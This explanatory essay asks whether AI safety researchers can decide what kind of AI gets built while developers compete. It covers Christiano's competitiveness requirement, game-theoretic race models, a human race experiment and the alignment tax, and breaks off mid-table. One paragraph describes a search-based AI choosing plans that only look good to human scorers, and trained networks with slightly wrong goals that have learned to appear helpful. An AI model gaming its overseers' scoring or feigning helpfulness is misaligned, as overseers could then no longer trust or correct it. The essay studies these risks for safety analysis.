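# Can AI Researchers Choose What Kind of AI Gets Built When Developers Do Not Coordinate?

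## The question and the argument behind it

Many proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, describe what kind of AI should be built, such as AI that answers questions but leaves action to people, AI that is honest by design, or AI that lets people correct it and switch it off. A long-standing objection is that AI researchers can't make this choice, because several companies and states compete to build AI, and a design that puts its makers at a disadvantage will lose ground to their rivals' designs. If this is right, a safe kind of AI will succeed only if an agreement restrains the rivals or if it is appealing enough to win without one.

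Suppose a team designs an AI to maintain payment software. When payments fail, the AI explains the fault and suggests a repair, which an engineer carries out. The team deliberately gave the AI no ability to change the software itself, so that it could do damage only through a person who follows its advice. A rival company then sells an AI that finds faults and writes, tests and installs the repairs overnight. Most customers want working payments more than explanations. The team can add the ability to act, sell to the few customers who prize caution, or close down. Although its design worked as intended, the team had no say over what kind of AI runs most payment systems.

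Tool AI only gives information or advice, while an agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself over many steps. The book chapter *Automating supervision of AI delegates* gives competition as the main reason to expect highly autonomous AI, since developers may build it for the economic or political advantage it brings, despite the moral, legal and safety questions it raises.

### Three senses of "choose"

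The nature of an AI system is the set of lasting properties that a designer might want to choose: whether it acts on its own, what goals it has, whether it is honest, and whether it accepts correction. Its nature does not include its price, its speed, or the quality of any single answer. For example, a system is dishonest if it has a steady tendency to mislead, not if it makes one false statement.

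The claim that researchers choose the nature of AI can mean that they know how to build a system with the properties they want. It can also mean that they get their own company to build it, over the objections of colleagues who have revenue targets and release dates to meet, or that they make it the kind of AI the world uses.

Technical safety work mostly tries to develop the know-how, which is far from complete, since a model can behave well on everything its developers tested and badly elsewhere. But the argument about competition would hold even if the know-how were perfect. The payment team knew how to build its system and had its employer's backing, but it lacked influence over buyers and rivals. The argument is only that AI researchers lack that influence too. People often talk past one another because of this ambiguity. Someone who says "we should build AI that only answers questions"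 may be describing a laboratory's plan, while someone who replies "you can't choose that" is usually predicting what the market will do, so both can be right.

### Developers, alignment and coordination

A developer is a company, state body or laboratory that trains advanced AI models. As of December 2026, the leading developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

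Commercial incentives affect all three. Training a leading model is very expensive, and Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that access to capital now decides much of the contest because money so often produces better models. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock market listing and a private placement. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $10 billion, and Pejic expects investors to view OpenAI less favorably because of the gap. On this account, a developer that gives up sales for the sake of safety loses revenue and also finds it harder to raise money for its next model. Pejic's prediction that only Anthropic and Google will stay in contention is speculative, but the argument that sales attract capital and capital produces better models does not depend on it.

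An AI is aligned, in the narrow sense that matters most here, if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who earlier worked at OpenAI, gave this definition in 2021 to Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. In a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which mainly requires more robust engineering, from social alignment, which also covers the harm a system does to people other than its operator. Social alignment problems typically arise where an individual's goals conflict with a group's, and solving them requires norms for developers and operators as well as engineering. Competition connects the two kinds of alignment, because even a purely technical fix for direct alignment becomes a group problem when the developer who adopts it bears the burden and everybody shares the benefit.

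Coordination is any arrangement, from shared norms to enforced law, that makes developers' choices depend on one another in an agreed way. There was little of it among leading developers in the summer of 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement to pause or slow down. However, the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them. Siegler also thought that the leading companies had eased off for a few weeks anyway, which would mean that developers can slow down without a formal agreement.

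### Christiano's requirement and his benchmark

Christiano made an early, compact version of the argument in his February 2017 essay *Directions and desiderata for AI control*. He wanted alignment methods to be secure, competitive and scalable, meaning that they should hold up even in very unfavorable circumstances, require little sacrifice compared with unsafe methods, and keep working as AI grows more powerful. He observed that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much one has to give up for safety.

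His ideal was an AI that does no harm and is as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Making it safe should not require extra engineering for each new field of use, require much more data or computation, or restrict developers to particular techniques. He also offered a more exact test. Let U be the cost of an unsafe system at a given level of capability, and S the extra cost of making it safe, including research and running costs. A method succeeds if S/U falls towards zero as capability rises. Suppose safety adds 10 units to the cost of a system that costs 100, and later adds 100 to the cost of a more capable system that costs 10,000. The share has dropped from 10% to 1%, so the method is on course to pass. If the share stayed at 10% as capability rose, the method would fail.

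Christiano gave two reasons for so demanding a standard. First, researchers can often tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but if it is not, they have great trouble judging how far short it falls and can easily persuade themselves that the shortfall will probably be fine. Second, "You can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques." If safe AI is less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this, but Christiano thought it would be very difficult within one country and harder between countries, since a state that handicapped its own AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one. He similarly argued that deliberately holding AI at human level would work only as long as everyone with access to AI kept to that limit.

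Christiano's version was milder than the slogan that safety must require no sacrifice. He expected society to be able and willing to make some sacrifice for alignment, but held that a larger one makes coordination harder, so researchers should make coordination as easy as they can. He allowed that his requirements might be impossible to meet, in which case he wanted to understand exactly why. One objection is that nobody may ever establish that they are impossible, and researchers would then spend years pursuing a standard that good outcomes never required. This objection has some force against the demand that S/U vanish, but much less against the strategic point, which holds for any sacrifice large enough to tempt a rival to avoid it.

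In a March 2018 post, Christiano described how he used the requirement in his own work. He picked an AI algorithm that might be powerful and unsafe, worked out how it would cause trouble, and looked for a safer variant that performed nearly as well. The unsafe algorithm was his benchmark, and the further safety researchers fell short of it, the more pressure everyone would face to give up on aligned AI and accept the risk.

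Christiano's worked example resembles AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Developers train a network to predict what the AI will do and observe next. People score promising sequences of actions, shown with the predicted observations, and the developers train a reward function to predict those scores. The system then searches for actions that will score highly. Christiano thought it plausible that such a system could decisively outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful, but he expected it to go wrong in two ways. First, people can score only what they see, so a strong search will find plans that look good on the sensors without being good. Second, many different networks would do equally well in training, and some of them would have slightly wrong goals and have learned to appear helpful. A safety researcher has to fix both problems while keeping nearly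 all of the system's power. *Prize for probable problems*, another of Christiano's posts, extends this to a programme of finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well.

The benchmark is hard to meet because it keeps rising. A safe design that matches last year's unsafe systems must also match this year's, and the people improving those systems may have no interest in safety.

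### The argument in six steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows, with a condition under each step that would make it false.

1. Several developers can build advanced AI, and none of them can bind the others. A developer so far ahead that the rest stopped mattering would make this false.
2. Rivalry rewards the AI that performs best, costs least and comes first. This fails if buyers, investors or courts reliably make unsafe designs less profitable than safe ones.
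3. Safe designs lose something on these measures. A safe design that matched its best unsafe rival in performance, cost and date of arrival would be a counterexample.
4. Developers and users therefore abandon safe designs. They would not if the loss were too small to outweigh law, reputation, habit or their own wish for safety.
5. So researchers cannot settle by decree what AI is. This is false if some of their early decisions stick, because later developers find it cheaper to copy them than to start afresh.
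6. So safe designs need strong coordination, or must outcompete unsafe ones. Any third route, such as a weak norm that happened to be enough, would break the "or".

At the end of 2026, there is good evidence that several developers can build advanced AI. Much of it comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of leading open-weight models with the dates when a public closed model first reached them. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap in scores was once much wider. On a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are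 open models catching up*, the open model Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 points, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within 1.5 points of GPT-4o.

Open weights also make it harder to bind others than the number of companies suggests, because anyone who downloads a model can try to train away a property its developer wanted to keep. However, Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a leader's real head start may be longer than three months.

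People have long disagreed about how much of a head start one developer would need to choose for everybody. Some people who think about AI risk have held that a sufficiently powerful safe AI would be enough, since its owner could buy out or control every other project. In a 2018 interview, Christiano called something like this conceivable but thought early developers were much more likely to work in a world already full of AI almost as good as theirs, with little breathing room. Lags of three to six months fit his expectation better, at least for publicly visible models.

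Buyers can easily compare models on performance and cost, which competition is supposed to reward. Artificial Analysis reports each model's score beside its cost per task, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. Customers would notice at once if a safe design cost twice as much for the same work. They could not tell from these figures that it slightly lowered the chance of a disaster, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

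Rivalry between developers is only part of the pressure. In the 2018 interview, Christiano called competition, "in some sense", the only reason there is a problem, but added that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without any competition, because most people want to be richer next year and would put AI to work as soon as it was practical. Users also add pressure. Christiano told Filan that a person who stops delegating work to AI has to delegate it to something else, and if nothing else is comparably efficient, opting out becomes a hard coordination problem. An agreement among developers alone would not remove this demand for AI.

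The evidence is most mixed on the step that says safe designs lose something. The research paper *Information Hazards in AI Races* treats a trade-off between safety and performance as inherent in risky races, because each contestant has to divide limited resources between the two. The essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) makes a stronger claim. It argues that if researchers keep showing that AI needs further safeguards and governments don't enforce them, only the cautious laboratories will adopt them and slow down, so good safety research ends up giving the lead to the reckless laboratories that ignore it. As an example of a financial risk that a cautious company has already faced, the essay cites Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products.

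Yet the same essay concedes that the top laboratories have similar capabilities even though they treat safety very differently, and predicts that this will not last. The prediction may be right, but the observation counts against any claim that caution has so far made a developer fall behind the leaders, and by November 2026 Anthropic's model was first in the ranking.

The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. Even if safe designs lose something, people may not abandon them. Customers often accept slower and more expensive products, and whether they do so here depends on the size of the loss and how severely the market penalizes it. On a strict reading, any disadvantage is enough to make people abandon a safe design, so researchers have no say without a perfect design or a binding agreement. Christiano treats it as a matter of degree, with larger disadvantages requiring more coordination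 to keep a safe design in use. His reading is far easier to defend, but it doesn't support the fifth step's flat "cannot". It implies that researchers could have almost no choice or quite a lot, depending on their design's disadvantage and the available coordination.

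## Why developers who want safety may still give it up

Competition alone doesn't make developers careless. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skimping on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize companies in older industries for unsafe products. These penalties limit how far competition can reduce safety. They expected such pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because regulators and buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is.

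A race is a contest in which developers gain by being first or best and can speed up by taking more risk. Developers that keep cutting safety to get ahead of one another may all end up worse off, and they expose everyone else to the extra danger. A price war between shops may also leave them all poorer, but the shops don't speed up by taking more risk, and their customers get cheaper goods.

Whether AI developers are in a race therefore depends partly on how much of an advantage being first brings, which is the second step of the argument. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some economists think late entrants usually do better than pioneers. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They add that a race needs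 no finishing line, because companies may simply keep trying to stay ahead. That seems closer to the present situation, since rivals now match a leading model within months.

### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

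A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the strongest leads the next by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by setting its own safety below s − D, because it has to make up the gap in capability. Winning in this way is worth just under s − D to the runner-up. Standing aside is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works, multiplied by the value to the runner-up of the leader's success. So the runner-up stands aside as long as

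s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or equivalently s ≤ D/e.

The leader's safety in equilibrium is therefore D/e, up to a maximum of 1. In equilibrium, no team would want to change its choice while the others keep theirs.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05. Standing aside is worth 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the runner-up, so it has nothing to gain by trying to win. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety of almost 0.3, while standing aside would be worth only 0.1, so it would take the risk. With enmity at 0.4, the leader can choose a safety of 0.5 without being overtaken, and with enmity at 0.2 or less it can choose total safety.

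This example clearly illustrates the fourth step of the argument. Both teams think a disaster is the worst outcome, and the leader would choose total safety if it had no rival. It gives up three quarters of its safety because a more careful leader would lose to a less careful rival.

If two teams are exactly level, D is 0, and the formula sets the winner's safety to 0 as long as the teams mind each other's success even slightly. This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score wins everything, however small its lead. In a real market, a small lead would improve a developer's chances without guaranteeing success, so close competition should reduce safety but not eliminate it. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions always slow a team down. Their model can show what follows if safe designs are at a disadvantage, but it can't establish that they are.

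### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues next let capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in skill matter more than differences in caution, and the risk of disaster falls. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

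| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk. One reason is that the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams, so the leader has less room for caution. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut their safety, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than among two.

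Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand, because a team in that position sees only a modest gain from cutting its safety a little. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety. Later work gives good reason to doubt that developers should therefore hide their progress. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a model in which publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners comes close to guaranteeing a win. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to trust one another, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

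### Whether cutting safety always pays

A developer's response to careless rivals matters, but so does what it would do if it were sure its rivals were being careful.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by cutting safety, whatever its rivals do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each developer prefers to maintain safety if the others do, and cuts it only if it expects them to cut it. The two games can look alike to an outside observer, because both can end with every developer cutting safety and wishing that none had.

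Some invented payoffs show how a prisoner's dilemma differs from an assurance game. Suppose two careful developers get 3 each, two careless ones get 1 each, and a careful developer with a careless rival gets 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the careless rival gets 4 and an assurance game if it gets only 2. Askell and colleagues compare the two choices using p, the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful has an expected payoff of 3p in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careless has an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, so it is better by 1 whatever p is. In the assurance game, being careless has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so being careful is better when p is above one half.

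Trust therefore doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, at least if the developers play it only once. In the assurance game, a developer will be careful if it is 60% confident that its rival will be, but not if it is only 40% confident, even though it wants the same things in both cases.

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game determines how much coordination they need. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example through fines, legal liability or the threat of retaliation in later rounds. In an assurance game, it can be enough to give developers good reason to believe one another, and published test results or visits by outside inspectors might do that. Askell and colleagues observe that any change of payoffs or beliefs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game such as the stag hunt, but the reverse doesn't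 hold.

They list five things that make a developer more likely to cooperate: more confidence that the others will, a larger gain when everyone does, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a worse outcome when everyone is careless. A developer or a government can partly control some of these. For example, if a careful developer with a careless rival got 0.5 instead of 0 in the assurance game above, it would only need to be more than one third confident that its rival would be careful. A close race reduces trust because each front-runner has more to gain from being careless and knows the same is true of the others.

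People disagree about which game describes AI development. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that it is a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the payoffs are ordered as in that game, and notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed arms races as stag hunts. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the contest to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. They think advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the danger, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, a well-informed state or company would not want to race even for selfish reasons.

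Whether developers give up safety may depend on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that decide at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which both firms race at full speed, and for others in which the firms pace themselves, advancing no faster than safety research once they have caught up with it.

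They find two cutoffs for the hazard of racing, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing. Between the cutoffs, pacing and all-out racing are both equilibria, so the firms' situation closely resembles an assurance game. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing possible at lower levels of hazard.

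One of their examples lies in this middle range, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9. If both firms race, each gets 0.345 for every unit of its starting profit. A firm with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing gets 0.340. By their formulas, two firms that are level and slow down together get 0.40 each. Slowing down alone costs a firm about 1.5%, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, even though both would gain 16% by slowing down together.

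Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain at these middling levels of danger. The longer a firm can develop a model privately, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. This is another reason to doubt that races are safer when firms can't see each other's progress.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Their companies could be in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games each player prefers everyone being careful to everyone being careless, and so would support a common slowdown. A better test of which game they are in would be whether a company holds back when it is confident that the others are already doing so.

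### When more capable systems are harder to make safe

Jensen and colleagues treat safety as something that developers buy. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which improves the odds that it causes no disaster. A disaster costs every developer something, whoever wins. If X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety, then

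performance: p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

safety: s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>

The exponents α and β measure the returns to each kind of spending (unrelated to the α and β of Fudenberg and Koh), and A and B are constants. The important quantity is θ, which measures how quickly safety becomes more expensive as performance rises. If θ is 0, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one.

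If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by four, its safety changes by a factor of 4<sup>α − θβ</sup>. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, as in one of Jensen and colleagues' examples. If θ is 0.5, safety rises by about 41%. If θ is 1, it doesn't change. If θ is 2, it falls by half, so a developer with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of avoiding a disaster now has odds of 2 to 1, and its chance of causing one rises from 20% to 33%. This happens even though the developer is no greedier and spends the same share of its budget on safety, because as it grows, safety gets harder faster than safety research gets better.

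When developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if θ is smaller. When θ is large, the higher price makes developers cut back on performance, and the weaker systems they build are much easier to make safe. When θ is small, it mostly reduces their safety research.

The model is thus concerned with how fast the burden of safety grows with capability, rather than whether there is a burden at all. This is close to Christiano's test of whether S/U falls towards zero. Jensen and colleagues allow that θ may be low or even negative where customers insist on safety, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Measurements of the burden today indicate its present size, but estimating θ would require measurements at several levels of capability.

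A developer's lead also affects safety in this model, though not quite as Armstrong and colleagues describe. A developer with an overwhelming advantage can spend heavily on safety, while evenly matched developers spend less. But *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the model's authors, warns that a small lead can be worse than none, because those behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. For the same reason, a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival may reduce safety overall, as the rival takes more risk to keep up.

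### People playing the race

These models assume that developers calculate well and act on the results. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put real people in a simplified race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and had each play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

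In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

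Only winners risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their small earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn an average of 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more in the 10% group, about 61 each, but only about 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two.

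Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held up. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. Those findings need more caution, because anyone who searches this way will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. After an opponent's Unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high as otherwise. Another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, gave a smaller effect of borderline statistical significance. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

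The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han measured how the odds of an Unsafe choice changed with each step of lead. Their estimates imply that, after a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who would be equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe when level would choose Unsafe about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% of the time when one step ahead. The effect is barely significant, and it loses significance without players' first moves. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly reversed. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, which is unsurprising because players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe.

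To explain the choices, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players tend to imitate whoever is earning more. Each player follows one of four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy. When players imitate success closely, the most common strategy is always Unsafe in the 10% group, an Unsafe start followed by copying in the 60% group, and a Safe start followed by copying in the 90% group. The simulation matches the experiment best when imitation is weak and players often switch strategy at random, so it reproduces the broad pattern partly by treating much of the behaviour as noise.

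Copying matters because a player who never retaliates is easy to exploit. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize, and in the 60% group it carries less than a 7% risk of a setback. If the opponent copies that move in the next round, the lead disappears. But two players who both start with Unsafe and copy each other will keep playing Unsafe, even where both would be much better off playing Safe. They resemble the firms that keep racing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

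The experiment can't show how often companies cut safety. It also can't show that competition makes people cut it, because it had no comparison group of people developing alone. Every group was in a race, and only the size of the setback varied. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake over about twenty minutes. They had no customers, colleagues or courts to worry about, and a setback hurt nobody else. Companies also have boards, lawyers and institutional memory, which could make them either more careful or more ruthless than strangers online. The experiment does suggest that people with no particular taste for risk may take more of it when their opponents do.

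Replacing the people with AI doesn't solve the problem. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models as players. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the game or miscalculated the payoffs, and some changed their choices when the researchers presented the same game differently.

### A developer's own disaster

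One objection is that a developer has a selfish reason to be careful, even if no law requires it to. A catastrophe it caused would harm its own staff along with everyone else, and the company would probably not survive.

This is true, and the models already include it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is worth nothing to the team that causes it, so a team with even a small lead keeps some of its safety precautions. Fear of disaster would end the race only if it outweighed both the prize for winning and the dislike of losing.

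*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these forces by considering three companies in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. A company that goes more slowly has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy what all three stand to gain.

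In Gan's main example, three companies race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Fear for their own prospects doesn't slow the companies to that pace, because each ignores the equal damage its speed might do to the other two and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first.

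Gan then removes each reason separately. If each company counted in full the danger that its research creates for all three, but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, which is still more than five times the risk under the common rule. So companies concerned about the damage to their rivals as well as to themselves would still race, though less intensely. If the companies instead went on ignoring the harm to one another, but speed no longer helped to win the prize, the chance would fall to 12%.

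These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. He borrowed the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. This makes it likely from the start that the prize for speed will explain much of the gap between racing and the common rule. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, removing the prize still closes 69% of that gap, compared with over 90% before. The risk also rises with the number of companies. With the contest as decisive as in the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% for two companies and 81% for four, which agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues found about extra teams.

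Real companies may be even less afraid of disaster than the ones in these models. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it has, so its potential liability stops growing once the damage exceeds its assets. A state might also think that losing the race is nearly as bad as a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

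The objection is strongest when the danger is both very high and widely recognised. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard makes all-out racing a bad choice even for a selfish firm facing a rival that never slows down. But real developers, unlike the two firms in the model, disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A developer that thinks the risk is small will see no selfish reason to slow down, and if it is close to the lead, its more worried rivals will have to decide whether to match its speed or let it win.

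## What safety costs and when the cost matters

The third step of the argument is that a safe design has some disadvantage against its rivals. Researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe design compared with the best unsafe one. Much of this tax isn't money. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, also counts developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance. If there is no tax, the safe design does everything the unsafe one does, at the same price and just as soon, so nobody has a reason to choose the unsafe one. With a total tax, making the system safe makes it useless, and people have to choose between unsafe AI and no AI. Extra money doesn't help then, because nobody knows how to build a safe system that can do the work.

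Christiano, in markovial's summary, sees two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes. One is to get developers to accept it. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds developers already use without making them much less competitive. Developers would have to coordinate for all of them to accept a large tax, but a safe design can compete without coordination if its tax is small enough.

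### Performance, cost and date

A design can keep up with its rivals in one respect and fall badly behind in another. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a design performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs about as little to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it about as soon.

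He offers quick guesses about how some approaches to safety would do on these tests. Training the most advanced AI available to have human values should add little cost and barely reduce performance, but it may be hard to get right, so it might not be ready in time. Iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train an AI to imitate people and then increase its power in stages, could be ready fairly soon but would probably cost more and perform worse. An AI that deliberately avoids having a big impact on the world might be cheap and fairly quick to build. It could do well in ordinary business, but it would be a poor adviser to a government in a struggle for power, because such advice is useless unless it has an impact.

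The kind of contest determines which test matters most. If the first AI to pass some threshold rapidly outgrew all the others, the finish date would decide almost everything. A project whose system was twice as capable at half the price would lose if it finished 100 days after a rival. If AI instead spread through the economy over decades, 100 days would hardly matter, but small differences in cost and performance would have time to affect the outcome. Kokotajlo suggests hoping for something in between, since a very hurried contest leaves no time to align AI and a very long one gives competition time to eliminate whatever is unprofitable.

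In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A design is training-competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead could build it without losing that lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method in which experts mark every step of an AI's reasoning might produce an excellent system, but too slowly for the developer to keep its lead. A system that only imitates people's answers might be cheap to train but never do better than those people.

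Kokotajlo's cost test combines the costs of building and running an AI system. A developer pays for extra training once and can spread that expense over all its customers, but it pays extra running costs for every answer, so those costs stay in the price for as long as the product is on sale.

### Turning cost into time

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a moderately higher cost is equivalent to a short delay. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

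Suppose an unsafe design reaches some score at a cost of C today, and a safe design reaches it at k times that cost. If costs have been falling 13-fold a year, the unsafe design cost C × 13<sup>t</sup> to run t years ago. The safe design is t years behind if its cost today equals that earlier cost, so 13<sup>t</sup> = k, and

t = ln k / ln 13.

For a design that costs 20% more, t is 0.071 years, or about 26 days. For one that costs twice as much, t is just over three months.

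The delay depends on how fast costs are falling, and that changes as a level of performance ages. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but that two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it. The formula then gives these delays:

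| Cost of the safe design | New level of performance (75-fold a year) | Average (13-fold) | Two-year-old level (4.7-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
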